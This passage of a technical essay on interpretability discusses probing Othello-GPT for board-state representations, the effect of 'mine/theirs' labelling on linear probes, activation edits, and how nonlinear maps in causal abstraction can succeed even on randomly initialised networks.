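| Probe | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would give an error rate of 47%. Probes on the random network do better because the network preserves some information about which squares the players have used. The nonlinear probe is hardly better than the linear one on the random network, so its low error on the trained network isn't due to the probe computing the board state by itself.

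A text-only baseline is stricter here than the random network. Garg trained a classifier on who had placed a disc on each square and when, but the classifier never computed any flips. Its error rate was about 20%, as low as the linear probe's on the trained network. The linear probe's result is therefore no evidence that the model tracks the board, though the nonlinear probe's result is.

To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 test positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that can't occur in a legal game.

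Earlier work on a model trained on Othello moves concluded that its representation of the board was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this depended on how the discs were labelled. Their linear probes never got above 75% accuracy when discs were labelled black or white, but reached 99.6% when each disc was labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

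The reason is that "white" is the XOR of "mine" and "black is to move". A disc is white if it is mine and white is to move, or if it is the opponent's and black is to move. A linear probe that could tell which squares were empty, but had to guess the colour of every disc, would be right about 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of the time, close to what the linear probes achieved. So Othello-GPT apparently doesn't make this XOR linearly readable, even though "mine" is almost perfectly readable and whose turn it is depends mainly on whether the move number is odd or even. This counts against the strongest claim in the debate between Marks and Shah, that models make the XOR of any two readable features readable.

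Nanda and colleagues also changed the model's predictions with much simpler edits. They added a probe's direction to the activations to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per position. Using the same method to empty an occupied square reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

Their random baseline is less convincing. Linear probes on a random network scored 34% to 37%, about the same as guessing among the three labels at random. Always choosing the most common label for each square at that point in the game scored 62%, so these probes had evidently learned almost nothing. Garg's classifier, which scored 81% with the new labels, is a better comparison. A linear probe closed 92% of the remaining gap.

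*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes with the new labels succeed even on a single-layer version of the model. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of the game, the model often settled on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Editing the board representation still changed the model's predictions in that phase, so the model seems to use the board alongside some shortcut.

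### Interventions on random networks

The edits to Othello-GPT are strong evidence partly because the probes were trained only on board states, not to change the model's moves. Other methods train the intervention on the model's output, and these can succeed for the wrong reason.

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The experimenter looks for a part of the activations that corresponds to an intermediate variable in the algorithm, copies that part from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same swap. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match. This part may be spread over many activations, so the experimenter first applies an invertible map φ to the activation vector h, swaps some of the numbers in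 φ(h), and maps the result back. She trains φ to make the network's output match the algorithm's.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions a suitable φ exists for every pairing of an algorithm and a network that both solve the task. One assumption is that different inputs always give different activation vectors. A sufficiently flexible φ can then work like a lookup table, mapping each swapped vector to one that makes the later layers produce the required answer. The algorithm's steps are then in φ, and the network needn't follow them.

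Sutter and colleagues found that such a map can be learned from limited data and can work on new inputs, neither of which the theorem guarantees. They found this even with random networks, which don't solve the task and so aren't covered by the theorem. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a nonlinear φ, accuracy on held-out sentences was close to 100% in randomly initialised models of every size they tested. It was over 80% in small random networks on a different task, comparing pairs of vectors.

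Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy on the sentences with names only in the fully trained model with 410 million parameters, and their accuracy improved roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task. A linear φ can therefore provide evidence about what training did, unlike the most flexible φ, which succeeds even before training. Researchers who probe with flexible classifiers face the same trade-off, which Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure was meant to address.

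In practice, nonlinear maps don't fit every algorithm. For an algorithm that copies its first input and computes the answer from it, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small in that case. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical reply, points out that some of these maps could not be learned. But a method that fails on some algorithms can still give false positives on others, so an experimenter should run the same search on a reinitialised model, with the same kind of map and the same amount of data.

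The Othello edits would pass a similar check more easily. Their baseline was the unedited model. A stricter baseline would add a random vector of the same length, or the direction for a different square. Either would disturb the model's predictions, but neither is likely to cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, because the model would have to predict almost exactly the moves that are legal on the altered board.
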